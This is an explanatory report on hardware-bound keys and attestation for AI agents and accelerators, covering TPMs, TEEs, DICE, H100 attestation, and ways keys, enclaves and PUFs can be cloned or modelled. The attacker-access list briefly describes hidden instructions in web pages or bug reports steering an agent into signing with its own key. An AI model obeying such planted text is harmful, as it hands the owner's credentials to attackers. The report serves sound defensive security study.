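# Hardware-bound access keys for AI systems and whether an attacker can copy them

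## What a hardware-bound key is and what copying it would mean

A hardware-bound key is a private cryptographic key that a chip uses internally and, by design, never releases. Computers use such keys to prove which machine they are. Phones and laptops have had them for years, and servers that run AI systems have them too. Several proposals from 2026 would give AI agents (programs that use a language model to act on other computer systems) an identity based on such a key. Unlike a leaked password, which anyone can use, a key that never leaves its chip should work only where the chip is. How far this holds depends on what an attacker can access and on what counts as a copy.

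### One login, step by step

Hardware-bound keys rely on digital signatures. A key pair consists of a private key *sk*, which makes signatures, and a public key *pk*, which checks them. Signing a message *m* produces a short string *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*), and anyone who has *pk* can check it by computing Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns true or false. In a secure scheme, nobody without *sk* can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, no matter how many old signatures they have seen. Knowing *pk* is also no practical help in finding *sk*, so the owner can publish *pk*.

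A signature alone does not prove that anybody is there now. An eavesdropper who records a signed "let me in" today can send it again tomorrow, and NIST's *Glossary*, from the US standards institute, accordingly excludes replay from the things a signature protects against. The cure is a challenge-response protocol, in which the message to sign is new every time. With a hardware-bound key it runs like this:

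1. In advance, the chip generates the pair, and the verifier (the party that will later grant access) records *pk* against an account.
2. The agent's software contacts the verifier and names the account.
3. The verifier draws a large random number *c*, the challenge, and sends it.
4. The software hands *c* to the chip. The chip computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *c*) internally and outputs only *s*.
5. The software sends *s* back.
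6. The verifier computes Verify(*pk*, *c*, *s*), checks that it issued *c* a moment ago and has not already accepted an answer to it, and grants access.

The challenge has to be unpredictable as well as new. NIST defines a nonce as a value that never repeats with the same key, but notes that it may still be predictable. An attacker who could predict next week's challenges could collect valid answers to all of them in one hour with the chip.

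A valid signature shows the verifier that somebody was able to make this key sign this number just now, but not which program requested the signature or where the chip was. Much of the confusion about copying comes from assuming that a valid signature shows more than this.

Unlike a hardware-bound key, an API key, the usual credential for software that calls an online service, is itself sent with each request, and the verifier compares it with its records. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) defines it as a static credential. It is a bearer secret, meaning that it works for whoever holds it, from any machine. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes the theft of such secrets in 2025, when malicious versions of Nx, a software package, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by getting AI tools already installed there to search for them.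 Bearer secrets are still common for agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6% for organisations that run agents on shared API keys.

A private key in an ordinary file, such as the SSH keys developers use to log in to servers, falls between the two. Public-key cryptography keeps the key off the network, but malware that can read the file can still take it, so Ganesan rightly counts such keys as bearer secrets. Keeping the key from the rest of the computer takes a chip. At the highest of its three assurance levels, US federal guidance by Choong, Regenscheid and colleagues (2025) requires the key to be non-exportable, in addition to requiring proof of possession.

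### Certificates, attestation, TPMs and TEEs

The login above assumes that the verifier already has the right public key. For an unfamiliar chip, the verifier needs a certificate, which is an issuer's signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device. The issuer's own key may have a certificate from a higher issuer, and so on up to an issuer that the verifier trusts outright. This is called a certificate chain, and AI accelerators have one that runs from the individual GPU to its manufacturer. By NIST's definition, a certificate indicates that its subject has *sole* control of the private key. That may be true when the certificate is issued, but if somebody later copies the key, the certificate will still validate.

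Attestation also shows what the device is running. The hardware takes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of loaded code or settings that changes if they change. It then uses an attestation key to sign the measurements together with a fresh challenge, and the verifier compares them with the values it expects. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) treats this as proof, for a verifier that cannot inspect the machine, that the expected program is running and not a modified one. An attacker who steals a login key can pose as one account holder, but stealing an attestation key is worse because it lets the attacker vouch for software that is not running.

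A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a standard component that stores keys and signs measurements of the software a machine has loaded. Some TPMs are separate chips on the motherboard, and others are firmware inside the main processor. As the machine starts, each stage of software hashes the next and sends the hash, called a measurement, to the TPM. The TPM hashes this measurement together with the current value of a register, then stores the result in that register. Software can update the register this way but cannot set it to a value of its choosing, so the final value depends on everything loaded and the order of loading. Virtual TPMs offer the same commands but are software provided by the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. Whoever controls the hypervisor can therefore control their keys.

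A TPM protects keys but not the programs that use them. Those programs can be protected by a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates code and data from the machine's operator. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains this as a separation of three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, a processor vendor secures it, and the customer controls the data. The protected area may be a single program, which Intel's SGX calls an enclave, or a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. A program in a server TEE may keep a private key in its working memory. The key then passes in encrypted form through ordinary memory modules, which are less secure than the inside of a dedicated chip. The 2025 attack TEE.fail exploited this weakness.

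### Which of these is the AI?

In the phrase "the AI's key", "the AI" could mean at least four things. It could mean the model weights, which are a file of numbers, or the running process, which is one execution of a program that has loaded them. It could also mean the agent account, which is a database entry with a name, some permissions and one or more public keys, or the physical chip. Otsuka and colleagues use a slightly different list, which separates the configured agent from the authority delegated to it and leaves out the chip. They make these distinctions for the same reason, which is that people who conflate the levels end up with mismatched solutions.

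Model weights and code can be copied exactly. Two deployments of the same weights run the same model, and one configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. Only the chip is hard to copy, so a hardware-bound key identifies a machine. Using the key to identify an AI also requires linking the chip to the software that the hardware has measured, and that software to the weights it loaded.

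A hardware-bound key may not show which model is using it or whether that model also runs elsewhere. If a laptop's TPM holds a login key and nobody asks for measurements of the loaded software, the TPM will answer a challenge the same way for the original model, a replacement, or a thief's script. If the attestation does include a hash of the weights, the verifier learns that this machine loaded those weights, but not how many other machines have. Stealing a model is therefore different from stealing its identity, and a good defence against one may not prevent the other.

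### "Cannot be extracted, cloned, or transferred"

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, April 2026) makes the boldest claim for such keys. It proposes giving every AI agent and robot a permanent identifier and tying it, where hardware is available, to a security component. Drake writes that the manufacturer-certified key in that component "cannot be extracted, cloned, or transferred". The registry's defence against mass-produced fake identities depends on this, because making *N* identities would then take *N* physical devices.

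The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft. Anyone may submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, and submission implies no endorsement. Drake intended the April version for the standards track. By May he had changed it to an experimental, independent submission but kept the absolute claim. The current revision, dated 27 October 2026, is still an active individual draft. It is not in any of the streams that lead to publication, and it expires on 30 April 2027.

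Drake dropped the claim in the October revision. Drake now writes only that the system "resists extraction or cloning" of the key, and warns that malware on the legitimate host may still be able to use it. The change is more significant because it goes against Drake's own interest, as Drake also runs 1id.com, a company that registers agents under the scheme. The April wording was already too strong when it was written. It covered virtual TPMs, and Drake's table of trust tiers in the same document noted that the hypervisor controls their creation. The word "transferred" was also wrong, because a chip can change hands along with the computer around it. Drake now acknowledges that "whoever holds the device can sign with its proof key."

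Still, the April sentence is the right one to test, because it describes what many buyers of such hardware think they are getting and combines several things that can go wrong separately.

### Four outcomes that pass for copying

An attacker who extracts the private key has a literal copy of it and can sign anything, anywhere, for as long as verifiers accept the key. No mathematical test can distinguish the attacker's signatures from the chip's own, so a verifier must look for other evidence of copying. In Ganesan's design, each signed login includes a counter that must always rise, and a counter that fails to rise is treated as a sign of cloning.

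A verifier can also accept a second key as genuine even though no secret has left any chip. The attacker makes a new key pair and gets somebody to vouch for it. Drake describes two ways this can happen. In the first, a dishonest registrar, the organisation that enrols agents, labels software keys as hardware. A central index of devices will not detect this if the registrar invents the device fingerprints. In the second, the registrar is honest but cannot check whether the key is in hardware. Where a platform offers no remote attestation of its protected keys, the draft allows "trust on first use", in which the registrar accepts the first key it sees and relies on the client's claim that the key is in hardware. A software key can produce the same exchange of messages as a hardware key. 1id.com enrols Apple devices this way.

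An attacker who only wants access doesn't need to possess either kind of key. Code running on the machine with the chip can request signatures from it, including for challenges forwarded from elsewhere, while the chip works as designed. This access usually ends when the attacker can no longer run code on the machine, though sessions already open may continue, and a few minutes may be enough for the attacker's purpose.

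The last outcome is a copy of the software rather than the key. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a machine's operator starts the same enclave twice. SGX prevents anyone from copying an enclave's live memory into another enclave, and data that an enclave has encrypted for storage cannot be decrypted on another machine, because the encryption key depends on the processor. But that key otherwise depends only on the identity of the program or of its developer, so a second instance of the same program on the same processor derives the same key. If a verifier attests one instance and gives it a secret, and that instance stores the secret on disk, every other such instance can read it. Intel acknowledges that it has no mechanism to tell these instances apart.

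The damage from cloning depends on the application. If a password manager allows ten guesses, each clone allows ten more. Briongos and colleagues analysed 72 published SGX applications, mostly from their design papers, and judged 14 vulnerable. Three of the 14 already used hardware counters to stop an operator from restoring old data, but the counters did not help against clones. The same group built CloneBuster, which lets an enclave detect a clone competing for the same parts of the processor's cache. They report an F1 score (a combined measure of missed clones and false alarms) of up to 0.99. Otsuka and colleagues rightly say that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of a running AI agent without hardware binding, but on this evidence hardware binding is not sufficient either. Cloning could defeat a spending limit kept inside the agent's enclave in the same way as the limit on password guesses.

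Each of these outcomes needs a different remedy. If an attacker extracts the key, the owner must replace it and verifiers must stop accepting the old one. A falsely accepted key suggests a fault at the issuer, which replacing the chip would not fix. If an intruder is using the key remotely, the first step is to remove them from the machine. If the software has been duplicated, the application needs to change.

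### What the attacker can reach

Whether any of this is feasible depends on access. In rough order, from least to most:

1. A remote attacker can send and receive network messages. With AI agents this includes text that the agent will read, such as a web page or a bug report with instructions hidden in it. Such an attacker has no contact with the chip, but may steer the agent into using its own key.
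2. Code on the same host runs with the user's ordinary privileges, for instance through a compromised software package. It can read the user's files, which is enough to steal most bearer secrets. Against a hardware-bound key it can normally do no more than request signatures.
3. An administrator controls the operating system or the hypervisor. This may be an intruder who has risen that far or the cloud company's own staff. Administrators can start duplicate enclaves, and they can see and redirect whatever passes between programs and a TPM.
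4. Physical possession allows an attacker to measure the chip's power use or radiation, disturb its operation, or insert equipment between the processor and its memory. Usually the person holding the machine can become its administrator as well.
5. A supply-chain attacker acts before the owner has the device, or controls a party whose signature everyone accepts: the chip's manufacturer, a firmware author, a certificate issuer. Such an attacker may be able to affect many devices at once, and may never need to touch the one in question.

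This order is not strict. A remote attacker who exploits a serious software flaw can become an administrator within hours, and a corrupt certificate issuer may have no access to any running machine. The order still helps in reading security claims, because a claim usually covers attackers up to some level and does not address those above it. Ganesan explicitly excludes administrators on a developer's machine and physical attacks on the secure hardware. Those exclusions are sensible for a developer's own laptop. In a rented data centre, however, the operator has administrative control and physical possession from the first day, and customers pay for a TEE to protect them from the operator.

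## How a chip's built-in secret becomes an identity others can check

A customer who rents an AI accelerator never sees the chip and learns about it only through machines the operator controls. The customer can verify the chip's identity only if the chip holds a secret the operator lacks and a chain of signatures links that secret to a manufacturer the customer trusts.

### A number burned into the chip

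Chip makers often store such a secret in one-time fuses, tiny elements that a pulse of current changes permanently. Each fuse holds one bit, so 256 of them can hold a 256-bit number. The number survives loss of power, and nobody can reset it. Other chips use a physical unclonable function (PUF), which derives a number from small manufacturing differences instead of storing one.

Factory equipment can generate the secret number and write it into the chip, or the chip can generate it internally so that it never exists anywhere else. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, leaves this choice to the manufacturer. Its *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines the secret as one that normally only the chip's start-up circuit can access, though the manufacturer or owner may also know it, depending on how the factory works. A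 customer cannot tell these cases apart by testing the finished chip. The Group requires the secrets to be statistically unique and uncorrelated, so that learning one chip's secret does not help someone guess another's.

The specification is stricter about what can read the secret number afterwards. Only the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which runs as soon as the chip resets, may read it. Typically, the reset opens access to the secret, and the engine closes that access before any later code starts. Access stays closed until the next reset. A designer can achieve this with memory that allows a single read, with hardware that checks whether the current instruction belongs to the engine, or with a separate secure processor. Engineers use debug ports to inspect a chip's internals. While one is active, any attempt to read the secret must fail or return an unrelated value, such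 as all zeros.

By the time an operating system loads, no instruction available to it can read the secret, even with administrator privileges. This protection blocks software reads, but it does not stop someone with laboratory equipment from measuring the chip while the engine is running.

### DICE: a key that depends on the firmware

The engine does not hand the secret to the firmware. It first hashes the code that will run next, then combines the hash with the secret in a one-way calculation and passes on only the result. If *U* is the chip's secret, *F*₁ the first piece of firmware and *F*₂ the second, the calculation goes:

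*C*₁ = HMAC(*U*, H(*F*₁))

*C*₂ = HMAC(*C*₁, H(*F*₂))

H is an ordinary cryptographic hash. HMAC is a keyed hash, which takes a secret key and a message and produces a fixed-length number. Nobody can feasibly compute that number without the key, or work back from the number to the key. The Trusted Computing Group also allows a plain hash of the two inputs joined together, but notes that this gives only about half as many bits of security as HMAC with the same hash function.

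The first stage of firmware receives *C*₁ and can derive a key pair from it. It also computes *C*₂ for the second stage, which can do the same for a third. According to Embedded Computing Design's *DICE offers enhanced security and unique device identification*, each stage has to protect the secret it receives. The same inputs always give the same result, so the chip recomputes these later secrets every time it starts and does not need to store them.

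A toy version shows how the result depends on the firmware. Instead of using HMAC, it adds the chip's secret to the firmware hash, squares the sum, and takes the remainder after dividing by 101. With a secret of 58 and a hash of 23, the sum is 81, its square is 6,561, and the remainder is 97.

| | Chip's secret | Hash of stage 1 | Secret for stage 1 | Hash of stage 2 | Secret for stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
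| Chip A, original firmware | 58 | 23 | 97 | 40 | 84 |
| Chip A, changed stage 1 | 58 | 71 | 77 | 40 | 54 |
| Chip B, original firmware | 12 | 23 | 13 | 40 | 82 |

Chip A's second stage has the same code in the first two rows, but its secret changes from 84 to 54 because the stage before it changed. Any key pair derived from that secret changes too. Chip B runs the same firmware that chip A originally did but ends up with different secrets. Anyone could reverse this arithmetic with a little trial and error, so real chips use HMAC and much longer numbers.

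Malware that replaces the first stage therefore receives 77, and it cannot compute 97 without knowing 58. A legitimate security patch also changes the secret that the firmware receives. If a bug in the old firmware leaked its secret, installing the patch gives the chip a new one, and verifiers can stop accepting the old one.

Reinstalling the old firmware brings back the old secret, 97, so a verifier also has to reject the old version. The scheme also does not help if an attacker uses a bug to take over the correct firmware after it has started, because the engine has already computed the hash, which still matches. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a device which leaks the secret of its authorised firmware may be open to impersonation, and it recommends erasing the secret from memory immediately after use. Some manufacturers can also update the engine. Since the engine does not measure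 itself, such an update normally leaves every derived secret unchanged, so customers have to trust the manufacturer's update process.

If a key changes with every update, no verifier will have seen the new one before. The manufacturer therefore certifies a key that stays the same, and the chip uses that key to certify the keys it derives later. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* documents such a chain, with six levels of certificates, for BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. The top three certificates come with the card's software image, and the factory writes the fourth into protected memory. The card generates the last two each time it boots. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the other contains a hash of the main firmware. The key belonging to the last certificate signs the card's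 measurements.

### The H100 from factory to report

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU of the Hopper generation, was its first with full support for confidential computing. The company has published the outline of how the chip proves its identity but keeps much of the detail private. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed more of it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, modified Nvidia's open-source drivers to record what passed between a confidential VM and an H100, extracted the certificates and reports, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents and talks. On their account, the identity develops as follows:

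1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique Device Identity Key into the chip's fuses and issues a certificate for its public half.
2. When the GPU starts, code that nobody can change begins the boot process. The GPU checks Nvidia's signature on each piece of firmware before running it.
3. The GPU mixes a fused secret with measurements of specific firmware to derive an attestation key pair. The Device Identity Key signs a certificate for the public half of this pair.
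4. A verifier, in this case a program inside the customer's confidential VM, generates a fresh nonce and collects the certificates.
5. If the certificates are valid, the verifier obtains a report signed with the private attestation key.
6. The verifier compares the measurements in the report with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

The chain has five certificates. Nvidia's root certificate is at the top, followed by one for the GPU model, one for the authority that provisions individual chips, the Device Identity Certificate, and the Attestation Certificate. The GPU supplies only the last two, and its driver supplies the rest. A malicious driver could therefore invent a root and build a consistent chain beneath it, so the verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own copy. The verifier also checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

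The signed report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of one component or group of settings. Recording every register and memory cell would be impractical, so Nvidia chose states that matter for security. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the graphics card. The verifier uses these version numbers to download two files of reference values from Nvidia, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. These files have their own certificate chains, which the verifier checks in the same way. It then compares each measurement with the permitted values. If they all match, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state, which lets programs run on it in confidential mode.

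A genuine, working GPU can fail attestation even if nobody has attacked it. Nvidia repairs some Hopper GPUs with faulty memory by blowing fuses that permanently turn off the bad channels. The repair changes the chip's measurements, and Nvidia warns in an advisory that drivers older than version r550.127.05 do not recognise the new values. The manufacturer therefore has to foresee every legitimate state of a chip or publish corrections to the reference values.

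A successful check depends on Nvidia at almost every step. Nvidia makes the chip, certifies its key, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values and reports which certificates it has revoked. The check tests whether a chip matches Nvidia's records, so it cannot detect an error in those records.

### What remains inference, and what newer chips change

Some of this account rests on indirect evidence, because Gu and colleagues could observe the drivers but not the inside of the GPU. They could see the certificates and reports that left the chip, but how the chip produced them is harder to establish.

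It is unclear which of the H100's several small security and control processors can read the Device Identity Key. Nvidia's patents assign attestation to one called SEC2, and on that basis Gu and colleagues write that only SEC2 can access the key. But in a 2023 talk at Nvidia's GTC conference, Antoine Delignat-Lavaud and Phil Rogers assigned attestation to the Foundation Security Processor. Gu and colleagues also associate the Device Identity Certificate with the start-up code of a third processor, the GPU System Processor, which is hard to reconcile with SEC2 having exclusive access. They argue that the choice between SEC2 and the Foundation Security Processor makes no difference to security, since both are inside the part of the chip that customers must trust anyway. That is right for a customer checking a report, but the choice matters more when estimating how likely the key is to leak,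 because a firmware flaw is more dangerous in a processor that can read the key than in one that cannot.

How the GPU derives its attestation key is even less certain. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the key as derived from measurements of security fuses set at the factory. The 2026 version replaces this with a fused secret combined with firmware measurements, which would make the H100 work much like a DICE device. A simple test would be to compare one GPU's public attestation key before and after an update to the measured firmware. The key should change if the firmware's hash is used to derive it, as in the toy example, and stay the same if only the factory fuses are used. Until Nvidia publishes the design or somebody runs that test, the newer description is the better guide, but it is still a reconstruction.

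According to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, checking a single GPU from the next generation, Blackwell, takes the same steps and software as checking a Hopper one, and the results have the same structure. Gu and colleagues found driver code suggesting that, from Blackwell on, SEC2 can start the GPU System Processor, a job that the Foundation Security Processor does on Hopper. They read this as Nvidia gradually concentrating early security functions in SEC2.

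Larger changes concern the connections between chips. When a confidential VM uses eight Hopper GPUs, data travels between them unencrypted, but Blackwell encrypts those links (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. This makes identity harder to check, because 72 valid GPU reports show that 72 genuine GPUs exist but not that they are all in the same rack. In a June talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed binding separate components into one trusted system among the problems the industry still has to solve. Without such binding, an attacker might substitute one component for another or relay a component's answers.

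### How a TPM separates the two jobs

The Trusted Computing Group wrote its DICE specification for components whose designers have no access to a TPM. A TPM also starts from a built-in secret, but uses it differently. Each TPM has its own secret seed, and strongSwan's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0* shows that a command derives an endorsement key from it. The derivation is deterministic, so the TPM can recreate the same key whenever needed. The manufacturer can issue a certificate for this key, which then serves as the TPM's permanent identity.

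The endorsement key does not depend on the software that the computer has loaded. The TPM's registers hold measurements of that software, and a separate attestation key signs them. After a firmware update, the TPM signs different measurements with the same attestation key. In a DICE device, the same kind of update changes the derived key.

Privacy is one reason to have a separate attestation key. Anyone who sees a permanent key can recognise the machine later, and two services that compare records can tell they are dealing with the same customer. A TPM can create different attestation keys for different purposes. tpm2-software (2020), a project that publishes TPM tools, considers this arrangement unnecessary where anonymity does not matter. It also warns that an unchanging host name or network address would identify the machine anyway.

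Another reason is that most endorsement keys can decrypt messages but cannot sign them. *Endorsement Keys are (Generally) Decrypt-Only* notes that some TPMs, such as the virtual ones in Google's cloud, have an additional endorsement key for signing, but the standard requires only the decrypting kind. A typical TPM therefore cannot use its endorsement key to sign a certificate for its attestation key, the way an H100 can with its device key. A certificate issuer needs another way to confirm that a new attestation key is in the same TPM as the endorsement key.

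The usual method is an encrypted challenge:

1. The TPM creates an attestation key. Software on the computer sends the issuer the public half, along with the endorsement key's certificate.
2. The issuer checks that certificate and calculates the new key's name, which is a hash of its public half and its attributes. One attribute states that the key can never leave its TPM.
3. The issuer picks a random secret and encrypts it, together with the name, to the public endorsement key.
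4. The TPM decrypts the message with its private endorsement key. It releases the secret only if it also holds the key with that name.
5. The software returns the secret, and the issuer signs a certificate for the attestation key.

Two TPM commands handle the encryption and decryption. *TPM2_MakeCredential()* (2021) describes the issuer's side, which is ordinary encryption of the name and a small secret. The important check happens in the TPM, where the command in *TPM2_ActivateCredential()* (2021) takes two keys, one to decrypt the message and the other to match against the name inside it.

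An attacker who has a genuine TPM might want a certificate for a key stored in an ordinary file. If the attacker submits the file's key, the issuer puts that key's name in the message, and the TPM finds no match and does not release the secret. If the attacker submits the name of a key that really is in the TPM, the issuer certifies that key, not the one in the file. Importing the file's key into the TPM also fails if the issuer checks the key's attributes, because a TPM will not mark an imported key as one that can never leave. An issuer that skips this check could certify a key that has copies elsewhere.

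### What a valid report proves

Nvidia describes GPU attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. More exactly, a valid report shows that a key signed a set of approved measurements together with this nonce, and that Nvidia's certificate chain connects that key to a genuine chip. Concluding that the chip itself produced the signature assumes that the key has never leaked. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the design is not meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks. A customer also has to check that the GPU that answered is the one doing the work, since researchers have already presented attestations from genuine GPUs that were not running the customer's program.

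"Known firmware" may still be unsafe. A matching hash shows that Nvidia approved the version, but that version may contain a flaw that nobody has found yet. Nvidia also notes that attestation is typically a one-time event at start-up, so a customer whose job runs for weeks may be relying on a check made weeks earlier.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the fields that a verifier returns, which include the hardware model and a unique device identifier but not the chip's location or owner. Somebody could keep a register of which company or building each identifier belongs to, but the GPU cannot confirm the entries. If the owner sells the chip or ships it to another country, its fused key stays the same and its reports remain valid.

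The GPU's report also contains no information about the AI model. Its measurements cover the chip's firmware and settings. In confidential mode, the customer's programs start only after the check has succeeded, so the report is complete before the model reaches the GPU. Evidence about the software in the confidential VM has to come from the CPU. Intel (2026) offers a service that combines CPU and GPU attestation in a single result. With suitable measurements, that result could identify the program that loads the model, or even the file of weights, but it would not show how the model will behave.

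## Keys derived from manufacturing variation, and attempts to clone them

A secret burned into fuses stays in the chip when the power is off, so an attacker with a laboratory can search for it without a time limit. A chip with a physical unclonable function (PUF) instead derives its key from manufacturing differences each time it starts, which leaves no stored key to find while the power is off. PUFs are called unclonable because no factory can reproduce those differences on purpose, but researchers have copied many PUFs, usually as software and at least once as a second chip.

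### How memory cells settle at power-on

Most commercial PUFs use static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory that almost every processor already contains. An SRAM cell stores one bit in a loop of two inverters, circuits that output the opposite of their input. Each inverter's output is the other's input, so the loop has two stable states, which represent 0 and 1.

When an SRAM cell powers on, nothing has been written to it yet, and both inverters begin to switch at once. If they were identical, chance would decide the outcome, but random manufacturing variation leaves one transistor needing slightly less voltage to conduct. That transistor starts first, and the loop amplifies its lead until the cell settles at 0 or 1. Most cells settle the same way nearly every time, and knowing how one cell settles is almost no help in predicting its neighbour. A block of SRAM therefore starts up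 with a pattern of bits that differs from chip to chip and roughly repeats on the same chip.

The repetition is only rough because some cells have almost perfectly matched inverters and can start up as either 0 or 1. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) explains that changes in temperature, supply voltage and age can flip other cells. *SRAM PUF* (Bijnens and van der Leest, 2024) reports an average noise level below about 15% in tests that included temperatures from −55 °C to 150 °C. Bijnens and van der Leest write for Synopsys, which sells the technology. A cryptographic key with even one wrong bit is useless, so the chip has to remove all of this noise.

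### From noisy bits to a stable key

The chip does this with error correction, which it sets up once, at enrolment. In the simplest method it picks a random key bit, repeats it seven times, and combines the copies with seven power-on bits by XOR, an operation that gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. The result is the helper data. At each later start, the chip combines the helper data with a fresh reading and takes a majority vote:

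| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Power-on bits at enrolment | 1011001 |
| Key bit 1, repeated | 1111111 |
| Helper data | 0100110 |
| Power-on bits later, one of them wrong | 1001001 |
| Later bits XOR helper data | 1101111 |
| Majority | 1 |

The helper data can be public. Someone who sees 0100110 cannot tell whether the key bit was 1 and the power-on bits 1011001, or the key bit was 0 and the power-on bits 0100110. Both are equally likely if manufacturing variation is equally likely to bias each cell toward 0 or 1. However, tampering with the helper data can stop the chip from recovering its key.

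Seven copies are not enough. Suppose each power-on bit has a 10% chance of being wrong. The vote fails if at least four of the seven are wrong, which has probability

Σ C(7, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(7−*i*), for *i* from 4 to 7, ≈ 0.0027.

The vote for a single key bit fails 0.27% of the time. A 128-bit key needs all 128 votes to succeed, so it fails with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0027)^128, or about 30%. Repeating each bit 33 times would cut the key's failure rate to roughly one in three million starts.

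However, more repetition reduces secrecy if the cells are even slightly biased towards one value. In *Security and Reliability Properties of Syndrome Coding Techniques*, Yu, Devadas and colleagues consider a PUF that produces 5,152 ones in every 10,000 bits. By the standard worst-case calculation, 33 such bits contain about 31.6 bits of unpredictability. The helper data can reveal 32 bits, which leaves no guaranteed secrecy, so Yu and colleagues conclude that every key bit leaks. This is pessimistic, because an attacker who guesses each key bit from the majority in the helper data would be right only about 57% of the time, and most of a 128-bit key would still be unknown. But a bias this small is easy to overlook, and a larger one would reveal more of the key.

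Designers therefore use stronger codes, which spread the redundancy over many key bits at once. They can also publish the positions of suitable PUF outputs instead of an XOR. Yu and colleagues find that this method does not leak information through bias as long as the outputs are independent. A final step compresses the corrected bits into a uniformly random key. Bijnens and van der Leest say that the Synopsys product makes a 256-bit key from as little as one kilobyte of SRAM, and that reconstruction fails less than once in 10¹² attempts on average. They put the failure rate below one in 10⁹ even at 25% noise.

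### PUFs that answer questions

An SRAM PUF in effect has a single response, which must never leave the chip. Other PUFs accept a huge number of inputs, called challenges, and openly return a response to each. Before the device ships, the verifier records a list of challenges and responses. Later it sends a challenge from the list, checks the response and crosses the pair off. The device needs no cryptography, which suits cheap sensors. Researchers call these strong PUFs and the single-key ones weak PUFs, but the terms don't refer to how secure they are. Weak PUFs matter more for the machines in this report because a chip that must sign attestations needs a fixed key. Strong PUFs, though, are the clearest example of how a device that is impossible to manufacture twice can still be easy to copy.

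The standard example is the arbiter PUF. Two electrical signals race through a row of stages, and each bit of the challenge decides whether the two paths run parallel or cross at that stage. At the end, a circuit called an arbiter outputs +1 or −1 depending on which signal arrived first. The delays add up, so a simple formula describes the whole race:

*r* = sign(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

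Here *w*ᵢ is the lead that stage *i* gives one signal over the other, and it varies from chip to chip. The challenge determines *x*ᵢ, which is +1 if the paths cross an even number of times from stage *i* onwards and −1 if the number is odd. Each crossing makes the two signals swap paths, so a lead on the upper path becomes a lead on the lower one.

With 64 stages there are 2⁶⁴ challenges, about 18 billion billion, so nobody can record all the responses. But the formula contains only 64 unknown numbers (65 in versions that add a constant). Each observed response narrows them down by showing whether one sum is positive or negative. A machine-learning program can start with arbitrary values for these numbers and adjust them until its predictions match the observed responses. It can then predict the responses to new challenges.

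A three-stage example from Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, shows how quickly this happens. Suppose an attacker has seen three positive responses:

*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ > 0

*w*₁ + *w*₂ − *w*₃ > 0

*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *w*₃ > 0

Three observations are enough to predict the sign of *w*₁ − *w*₂ − *w*₃ better than a coin toss. Adding the last two lines gives 2*w*₁ > 0, so *w*₁ must be positive, which makes a positive result more likely. If the weights come from independent normal distributions, the probability of a positive result is about 71% (Fei and colleagues give 72%).

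### Learned copies

Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, used a desktop computer worth under €1,000 and a €30,000 cluster to model arbiter PUFs of arbitrary length and several more complicated designs up to certain sizes. The number of challenge-response pairs they needed grew, at worst, only slightly faster than the size of the circuit. Most of their data came from simulation, so the attacks might have worked less well on real chips. A longer version by Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues, *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, added more than four million responses from real chips and reported nearly the same performance. An attacker can collect challenge-response pairs by eavesdropping on logins or borrowing the device, and the finished model is a file that anyone can copy.

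Designers tried to defend against this by making the formula harder to learn. An XOR arbiter PUF sends one challenge through several chains of stages and outputs only the XOR of their results. Modelling it takes much more computing time, but the circuit is also less reliable. If each chain is wrong 5% of the time, the XOR of nine chains is wrong about 31% of the time, which limits how many chains a designer can use.

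Using nine chains does not prevent modelling either. *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023) reports an attack on circuits built in programmable chips, in which the attacker chooses the challenges. For nine chains, 75,000 challenge-response pairs were enough to model each chain with just over 96% accuracy. Collecting the pairs took about 57 hours, and the modelling took two or three minutes. If the chains' errors are independent, the copy would predict the combined output correctly only about 75% of the time, so the 96% figure overstates its accuracy. That is still far better than guessing, and a verifier that tolerates noise has to accept some wrong answers.

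Measuring power use and timing helps the attacker further. *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels* describes attacks that use these measurements against designs with up to 16 chains and 512 stages, larger than the designs with eight chains of 512 stages that earlier work had recommended as secure.

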